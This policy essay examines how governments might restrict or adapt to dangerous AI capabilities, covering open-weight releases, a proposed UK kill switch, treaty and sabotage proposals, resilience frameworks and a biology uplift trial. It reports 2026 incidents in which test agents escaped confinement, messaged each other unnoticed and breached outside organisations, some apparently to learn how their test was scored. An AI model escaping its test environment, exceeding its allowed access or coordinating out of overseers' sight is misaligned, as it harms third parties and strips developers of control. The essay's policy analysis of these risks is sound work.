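Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3's file takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the set-up described in Mozilla's report uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the report calls the model open but not runnable by most people who have it. On the general index the report used, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A lag of four months therefore applies only to people with a data centre or a hosting service. Home users may not have to wait very long, though, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

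Many users who don't own the hardware to run a capable model can rent access to it. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched. A thousand attempts would cost about $46,000, which a criminal gang could afford. Chip scarcity is a more serious limit on a government or company that wants to run millions of agents at once, but it does little to stop a person who needs a few good answers about a pathogen.

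### Open release is a choice

The short lags depend on developers continuing to publish their models' weights, and developers can stop or publish only some of them. Alibaba, for example, has released the weights of several Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

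If every capable developer kept its best weights private, people who wanted a restricted capability would have to train a model themselves, steal one or get past a company's safeguards. The training route would again take years, from about two and a half to just over six in the $100 million example. Training costs might also fall more slowly, since small developers would have fewer strong models to learn from. Of the possible responses, keeping weights private could therefore lengthen the delay most.

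Restricting a capability works only if every developer holds back, because a single release is enough to end the restriction. Two weeks of extra work on safeguards may improve the version most people use, but it can't prevent a determined user from removing the safeguards.

Governments have not required such restraint either. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restraint also hurts defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

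### What the argument leaves standing

None of this is an argument against measures aimed at the frontier, as long as training the most capable models takes enormous computing clusters. Toner says her argument does not cover the danger that AI systems escape control, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to it.

She also supports temporarily delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities to lengthen the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time society has to prepare. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want little more than this. They expect AI to advance so fast that a year or two would make a large difference, and they worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about terrorists. For them, a restriction's eventual failure is not a strong objection to it.

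But loss of control eventually becomes a problem beyond the frontier too. If a frontier model can break out of a test environment, a less careful developer will later be able to build an equally capable one for much less money. Watching the frontier at least gives a government some time to insist on better confinement before that happens.

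## Controls across borders

A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own territory, fine the company that runs it and, if the law allows, switch it off. It has none of these powers over a data centre in another country. It can block a foreign AI service at home or penalise a company that sells there, but the model keeps running abroad. Most countries are in this position, because the developers of the most capable models are nearly all American or Chinese.

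### Britain's proposed shutdown power

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is mainly meant to protect essential services from hackers. Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed adding a power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored his amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the campaign group worked with him on it.

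The amendment would have let ministers create the power by regulation. To use it, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of an important computer network, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

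Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and rehearse the procedure regularly. Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

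The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel told MPs that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. The bill went to the House of Lords without his clause, and in September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar one there.

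The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said. Blocking models in the UK, the spokesperson added, would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the spokesperson also said companies were responsible for developing their products safely. Officials were still considering narrower measures against the most serious risks.

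Clement-Jones had made a different point when he proposed his amendment earlier that month, saying that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the proposal a "vital safety net". Supporters could also cite the head of MI5, who has warned about autonomous AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted that warning in a January debate in the Lords (Hansard, 2026).

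The government is right that an emergency power would not prevent AI development abroad, but the power could still be useful. If an AI system in a British data centre were disrupting hospitals, ministers would want to be able to stop it, and to have the equipment in place and its use rehearsed beforehand.

The power would have had a narrow reach, however. If the system attacking the hospitals were running in Virginia, closing data centres in London would not stop it and could add to the disruption. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Shutting one of their sites could cut off many customers who had nothing to do with the emergency. The clause would have allowed ministers to shut down the AI system alone, but they would have had to know which system to target.

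The clause also applied only to AI systems "made available" to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. It would arguably have missed an experimental agent in a company's private test and an agent that had copied itself onto a British server without permission, which are the cases that supporters of a shutdown power worry about most. Better drafting could have fixed this, but it would not have let ministers switch off a machine in another country.

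### Reaching foreign developers through their customers

Britain can still put pressure on foreign companies that want to do business there. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order an operator of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's product if they considered the order a necessary and proportionate response to a national security risk. The supplier need not be established in the UK, because the order goes to its British customer.

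A further government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could be covered by the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

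Smith objects that Britain has no developer of general-purpose AI of its own and depends on access to American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures suggest that existing regulation has reduced access to models only modestly, but they also show that Britain's leverage is limited, because a developer that dislikes the terms can leave the British market and continue its work at home.

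The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recognised this dependence in an October speech, saying that if the British state could not control the technologies the country depended on, neither could the people it represents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found little in his accompanying plans to change that, because they contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

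The United States had already shown how much more a developer's home government can do. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and the company disabled them for its customers. Onwurah cited that order in the Commons as a reason for Britain to worry about relying on foreign technology. The order is equally a reason to think that an effective shutdown power has to exist in the developer's home country.

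### Loss of control and the test breaches of 2026

A government can address many harms from AI systems without controlling where they are developed. Britain, for example, can regulate a foreign hiring tool when a British employer uses it. Loss of control is different because a system may cause harm abroad before anyone has put it on sale, as several did in 2026.

The largest case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the agents had exchanged messages for several days without anyone noticing.

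METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. It found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to have joined mainly to understand how the test was scored.

The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test was in April, so some of the activity may have gone unrecognised for about three months. Software that one of the models had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

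Regulating sales could not have prevented these breaches, because the systems were still in testing. A shutdown power in the victim's country would not have helped either, because officials would first have had to learn that an AI system was responsible. That took OpenAI a week, even with full access to its own records, and the agents had finished by then.

These incidents are evidence that confinement fails and that developers can be slow to notice. They are weaker evidence that a system could resist a determined effort to shut it down, since the companies did regain control. They also do not prove that the world needs a treaty, because all of them began at American companies, and American law could have required better isolation, outside monitoring and faster reporting. The case for an international agreement depends on the further claim that the US government will not restrain its companies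 very far while it expects Chinese developers to continue.

### A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop work towards superintelligence until it could proceed safely, but people could go on using existing models.

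The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

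Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to the data centre and check what they were used for. The table below shows how many unregistered chips a cheat would need to complete a training run in one year, at the same speed.

| Size of training run | Significance | Hidden chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | The proposed ban | About 80 |
| 10^25 operations | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | About 800 |
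| 10^26 operations | The threshold in California's SB 53 | About 8,000 |

Eighty chips fit in a small room, so inspectors could easily miss a minor violation. But a minor violation would produce a model well behind those already in use. A run large enough to advance the frontier would need many thousands of chips, along with the electricity and cooling to run them, which would be much harder to hide, though not impossible. The smuggling network that American prosecutors described in 2025 allegedly handled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or more than 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

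A cap on computation would also lose its effect as training methods improved. At the sixfold yearly decline in required computation that Ho and colleagues estimated, a run of 10^24 operations would match a 10^26 run today after about two and a half years. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient or helps people evade verification, for instance by spreading a training run over many small sites.

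The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. Chips come from a few factories, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a small machine. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. These methods might expose a large secret programme, which needs many skilled people, but they would often miss a small group. In the United States, courts might also treat a published algorithm as protected speech, as some did with encryption code.

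Under the draft, members would first put pressure on countries that refuse to join, for example by restricting their chip supplies. If a country appeared to be pursuing superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its project and, as a last resort, use military force against its data centres. The strikes on Iran show a risk of using force, because they interrupted inspections of its uranium.

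Whether governments would keep to such a treaty depends mainly on what they believe superintelligence would do. If leaders expect it to escape everyone's control, they have a reason to comply even without perfect inspections, because cheating would endanger their own country too. If they expect it to give a decisive advantage to the first country that builds it, a halt makes cheating more attractive, since a secret programme would have no competition. Better verification can reduce that incentive to cheat, but it can't persuade the two governments that superintelligence would escape their control.

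The treaty would also concentrate power. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and their companies already own most of the best closed models. Other countries would have to open their data centres to inspection and give up frontier development, with much less say over when the halt ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the resentment has lasted for decades. Under the AI treaty, the leading states would at least have to stop training larger models too.

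Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and each state would hold back because it knew this. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that the major powers are already in roughly this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and data centres are hard to defend.

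A rival would start with espionage and could move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep such a conflict limited, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance what they would do, and build large data centres away from cities.

An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, so a government must judge from incomplete intelligence how close its rival is. Satellites can detect a very large new data centre, but not a software improvement inside an existing one. If the government waits too long, the threat is useless, but if it acts too early, it attacks another nuclear power over a project that may have been harmless.

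States can escape the threat of attack by dispersing their data centres, putting them underground and keeping better secrets. Each step makes rivals less certain and gives them more reason to strike soon. Destroying a data centre also leaves intact any copies of a finished model held elsewhere.

Sabotage is also a flawed remedy for loss of control because it targets a state deliberately pursuing dominance, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a routine test that no rival government had reason to attack. The threat of sabotage might still slow the largest projects and so reduce the number of dangerous tests. But it would leave the decision to the very few states able to carry out such attacks, and other countries would have no vote and no inspectors to question.

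The strongest argument for deterrence is that it does not require trust. Governments that would never sign the proposed treaty may still hesitate to build something their rivals have threatened to destroy. That hesitation could also help bring about a treaty, because regular inspections are a much cheaper way to gain reassurance than espionage and air defences.

### Calls to slow down together

Calls for a coordinated slowdown, such as *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (both 2026), ask for much less than a halt. The second, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman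 promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company can see tests that outsiders never hear about. They might have noticed OpenAI's agents exchanging messages days before Hugging Face was attacked. This makes the first step the easiest to verify, and it is also the easiest to accept because a company gives up little of its lead. The pace of progress is harder to check. A company could postpone a release while using the new model internally to develop the next one, and the public would wrongly believe that progress had slowed.

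Companies also have strong reasons to drop out. One that slows down alone loses customers and investors to the others. Even if all the American companies slowed together, a year's pause could erase the American lead, because the best open-weight models, many of them from China, have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four to seven months. The lead might last somewhat longer in practice, since developers who train on the outputs of stronger models would have fewer improvements to copy.

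An agreement among the leading companies could protect them from newcomers, and competition authorities might treat it as a cartel. A government could authorise the agreement and extend it to smaller developers, but it would then have to decide how fast the industry should move. Some politicians want to go further. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who had warned that humanity might lose control. Wang co-wrote the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

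A slowdown is easier to start and to abandon than a treaty. That suits Paul Christiano's aim of gaining time to improve security and oversight, but the time is wasted unless people use it to make those improvements.

### The US–China dialogue

Any of these arrangements would need Washington and Beijing to at least tolerate it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. The talks are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American text, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised another exchange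 by November.

Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the talks. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents, but not limiting training.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's official account was more general. Xi said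 the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The military promise would be hard to verify even if it were put in writing, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

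The incident channel is more immediately useful. If another swarm of agents escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a prompt message could keep officials there from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one. But each government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, so the channel would work much better if both governments required developers to report incidents to them quickly.

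Neither the United States nor China has moved much closer to restraining its own developers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington extended its chip controls to rented computing power, and Chinese ministries objected. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

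As of December 2026, the two countries therefore have a forum for discussing AI risks and an agreement to warn each other of incidents, but they have announced no shared limit on training and no system of inspection. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami that month, where they were expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

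## Adaptation and resilience after a capability has spread

Governments have to plan for dangerous capabilities reaching people who will misuse them, because there is no shared limit on training and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Adaptation appeals to people who think restrictions are futile, but advocates of restriction need it too, because a restriction that ends before anyone has prepared for the danger only postpones the harm.

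### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how adaptation would work. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how available the capability is to users. Because this definition takes as fixed which AI systems exist and who can use them, it excludes export controls, staged releases and training a model to refuse requests, which the paper calls "capability-modifying interventions".

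They want governments to use both approaches, as in climate policy, where countries cut emissions and build flood defences. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of spending on climate change.

The framework divides the path to harm into five stages. In development, someone builds a capability, and in diffusion, various users gain access to it. In use, someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. The initial harm is the first damaging event, and the impact is the loss of life, money or security that follows.

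Adaptation can act at three points along this path. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile. Defence lowers the chance that a harmful use succeeds. Remedy limits the losses if it does. Criminal penalties count as avoidance because their main purpose is to deter people, even though courts impose them after the offence.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post explaining the framework, uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because governments enforced speed limits and attitudes to drink-driving changed. But manufacturers also added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags, which are closer to safeguards built into a model than to changes in society. Adaptation was also slow, since deaths had risen with the number of cars for much of the century.

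### A phishing attack, stage by stage

Bernardi and colleagues use spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person, as their running example. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government.

| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
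|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing messages | Training the model to refuse suspicious requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gains access to the model | Offering it only as an online service and cutting off abusers |
| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: keeping staff contact details private; prosecuting fraudsters |
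| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal reaches the designs | Defence: spam filters; staff training; requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Impact | The foreign government copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy: planting false designs among the real ones; discouraging experts from working for the buyer |

The measures in the last three rows are adaptation. They work whichever model the criminal used, and most would work just as well if he had written the messages himself. The final remedy relies on the fact that a weapon's written design is often of little use without its builders' unwritten knowledge.

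A simple formula shows what the three kinds of measure can achieve together. Let N be the number of attempts, p the chance that each one succeeds, and D the damage from each success. The expected harm is then:

H = N × p × D

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts (N), defence reduces the chance that each succeeds (p), and remedy reduces the damage from each success (D). If each measure halves its own factor, expected harm falls to an eighth. But if AI also lets criminals send ten times as many messages, expected harm ends up 25% higher than it was originally. Harm can therefore rise even when adaptation works well. The measures may also reinforce each other less than the formula implies, because a trick that gets past one employee may also get past the colleague who has to approve the request.

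Among the more drastic remedies, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a government could rerun an election if AI-generated media had misled voters badly enough to distort it. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections on other occasions. Bernardi and colleagues offer such measures to illustrate the framework and do not claim that the benefits of each outweigh its drawbacks.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Some of the information this requires can arrive very early. Reports of large training runs give clues about where new capabilities will appear, and tests before release show what a model can do. Later, usage statistics and incident reports show what people do with it. But information does not guarantee action, and Bernardi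 and colleagues recall that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### The adaptation buffer

AI may leave much less time than that. Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In practice the buffer can begin sooner, once tests or trends clearly forecast the capability. Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The buffer ends when malicious users can obtain the capability, for example from an open-weight model.

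According to Toner, developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Suppose hospitals need a year to replace vulnerable equipment, and open-weight models will match a new hacking capability six months after it appears. A clear forecast three months before the capability appears and a three-month delay in open release would together give the hospitals the year they need. If the hospitals do no work in that time, the delay only postpones the first attacks by three months.

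Short-term restriction is therefore useful because it gives defenders time to adapt, and how long it should last depends on how long the defensive work takes. Early forecasts can also give them time, without withholding anything from lawful users, but they are not always possible. If nobody predicts an unusually large jump in capability, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, defenders start adapting late.

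Many of the measures Toner suggests for this period do not involve AI. The table sorts some of them, along with proposals from Bernardi and colleagues, by the point at which they act.

| Kind of measure | Attack on a power grid | Release of an engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Cooperation between countries to find and prosecute attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials |
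| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws; training for grid operators | Vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid | Disease monitoring; stocks of protective equipment; rapid vaccine production |

Toner stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers her list only as a sketch. A government can buy masks within months, but a universal flu vaccine could take many years to develop and might never work. A buffer of four to seven months is enough for only the quickest of these measures, so governments have to begin the others long before a particular model makes them urgent.

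### Many defences or one choke point

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner and reject nonproliferation as a strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the strategy makes society brittle. If safety depends on only a few actors having powerful models, a leak, a theft or a cheaper way to train can undo it all at once. Resilience spreads defences over many places, so the failure of one matters less.

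Critics of nonproliferation also argue that it creates weaknesses. It reduces competition, so more products rely on the same model, and a flaw in that model exposes all of them. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restricting models to a few companies also gives only those companies' researchers the deep access that safety research needs.

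Kapoor and Narayanan sort resilience measures into four groups. The broadest protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. A second builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government. A third deals with AI more directly, through early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They call these three groups "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and stronger competition, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology, but they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these last measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

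The argument that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure is strong against a government that relies on nonproliferation alone, but much weaker against one that restricts a model for six months and uses the time to repair software, because the restriction adds a layer of defence without removing any.

Spreading defence across several layers helps only if the layers protect the same target. An arms manufacturer with a spam filter, trained staff and an approval rule has three chances to stop an intruder. But if a thousand hospitals each have only one poorly maintained firewall, a criminal can pick the weakest.

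### The history of cybersecurity

The main historical evidence for resilience comes from computer security. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the early internet enabled new kinds of attacks, including worms that caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested programs automatically, fixed flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not respond to the attacks by restricting access to computers.

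Some tools were already "superhuman" at finding software flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and more money for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society has already adapted, without extraordinary government action, to one leap in the ability to find flaws.

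They admit that the transition was painful. For a time attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action might have reduced the damage, and they expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

The comparison with fuzzers is also limited because a fuzzer only shows that a program fails. A skilled person usually has to work out whether the failure is useful and turn it into an attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did that work itself in most of its tests. AI may therefore remove the shortage of skill that limited attackers using earlier tools. Defenders benefit from the same automation, but they must also test each repair and install it on machines that people are using.

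Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about biological weapons relies on what an attacker must still do after finding information, which is to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills. Defences at those steps work whether the attacker learned from an AI model, a website or a university course, which is a good reason to invest in them. But if AI greatly increased the number of people who reach those steps, screening systems designed for a few suspicious orders would have to catch many more.

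### When is an intervention "extraordinary"?

In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's dangers are unusual because even its developers cannot foresee them, and that this may justify extraordinary government action. They identify three features of such action. It is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

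These marks distinguish the measures governments have tried quite well. The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models appears to have all three. Officials had found ways around the safeguards but had not reported an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the order came from the executive branch. The EU's duties for the largest models are also precautionary, but they went through the ordinary legislative process. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard chip export controls as a modest intervention, though not an effective way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

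After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. Lawmakers narrowed the bill, and the version that eventually passed left the information available and punished only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

The test suits misuse better than loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no malicious user was involved, so a rule requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests would have restricted the party directly responsible. After the attack, such a rule would no longer have been purely precautionary. Fairly strict regulation of how developers run their tests could therefore count as normal policy by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria.

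### Resilience as national strategy

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, by the American research institute RAND (2026), makes the most ambitious claim for this approach. It argues that resilience, defined as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, should be the central goal of public policy on AI. The paper draws on engineering, psychology and ecology, and covers the economy, individuals and communities, and national security. It contrasts resilience with the do-nothing approach governments took to social media and what it describes as their current wait-and-see approach to AI.

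Resilience is an appealing goal because people can share it while disagreeing about how fast AI will advance. A country that can restore its power supply quickly is better off whether the next failure comes from a superintelligence, an ordinary hacker or a storm. But almost any useful public investment can count as resilience. A government still has to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on hospital computers or vaccine factories, and that depends on which threats it thinks are likely to arrive soon.

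In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) gives governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", one that is bound to happen eventually in a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another. If AI makes such accidents common, the country that gains most will be the one whose benefits from AI most exceed the damage.

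Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 100 units of benefit a year but loses 40 to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same 100 a year and loses only 20. The first nets 60 units a year and the second nets 80, so the second country's total net benefit catches up eight years after the first began and is higher from then on.

Jackson's argument could persuade officials who see safety mainly as something that slows them in the race with China. It is less convincing about how companies will behave, because the company that causes an accident may not be the one that suffers the harm. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with a break-in that began in OpenAI's tests. Jackson deliberately leaves out of the scenarios how benefits and harms are distributed within a country, but that distribution affects who has a reason to invest in resilience.

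### Are defenders using the time?

Defenders have so far used only part of the time, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing shows. Bernardi and colleagues report that in an earlier programme, two US federal research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

Businesses seem no better prepared for accidents with their own AI systems. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Companies may overstate their readiness in such surveys, so the true share could be lower.

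A defence can easily lose political support, as the screening of DNA orders shows. Toner's model for this screening is the rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. A president can act quickly by executive order, but the next president can undo it just as quickly. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Gruetzemacher noted substantial efforts over the previous year to legislate on biological risks, but was unsure whether any had enough support to become policy.

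Kapoor and Narayanan found the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action, even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Members of Congress had written a letter asking for better coordination on cyber risks, but it contained only recommendations.

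One explanation for favoring restriction over resilience is largely political. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying. Resilience requires hospitals and taxpayers to pay for protection against products that make others rich. A tax on large AI developers could correct this unfairness, though it would make resilience less attractive to the industry.

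### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

How urgently society needs to adapt depends on how much AI helps an attacker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff gave no technical guidance, and those who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

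The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

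AI seemed to help more with the earlier steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they combined all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a more than twofold benefit.

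So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

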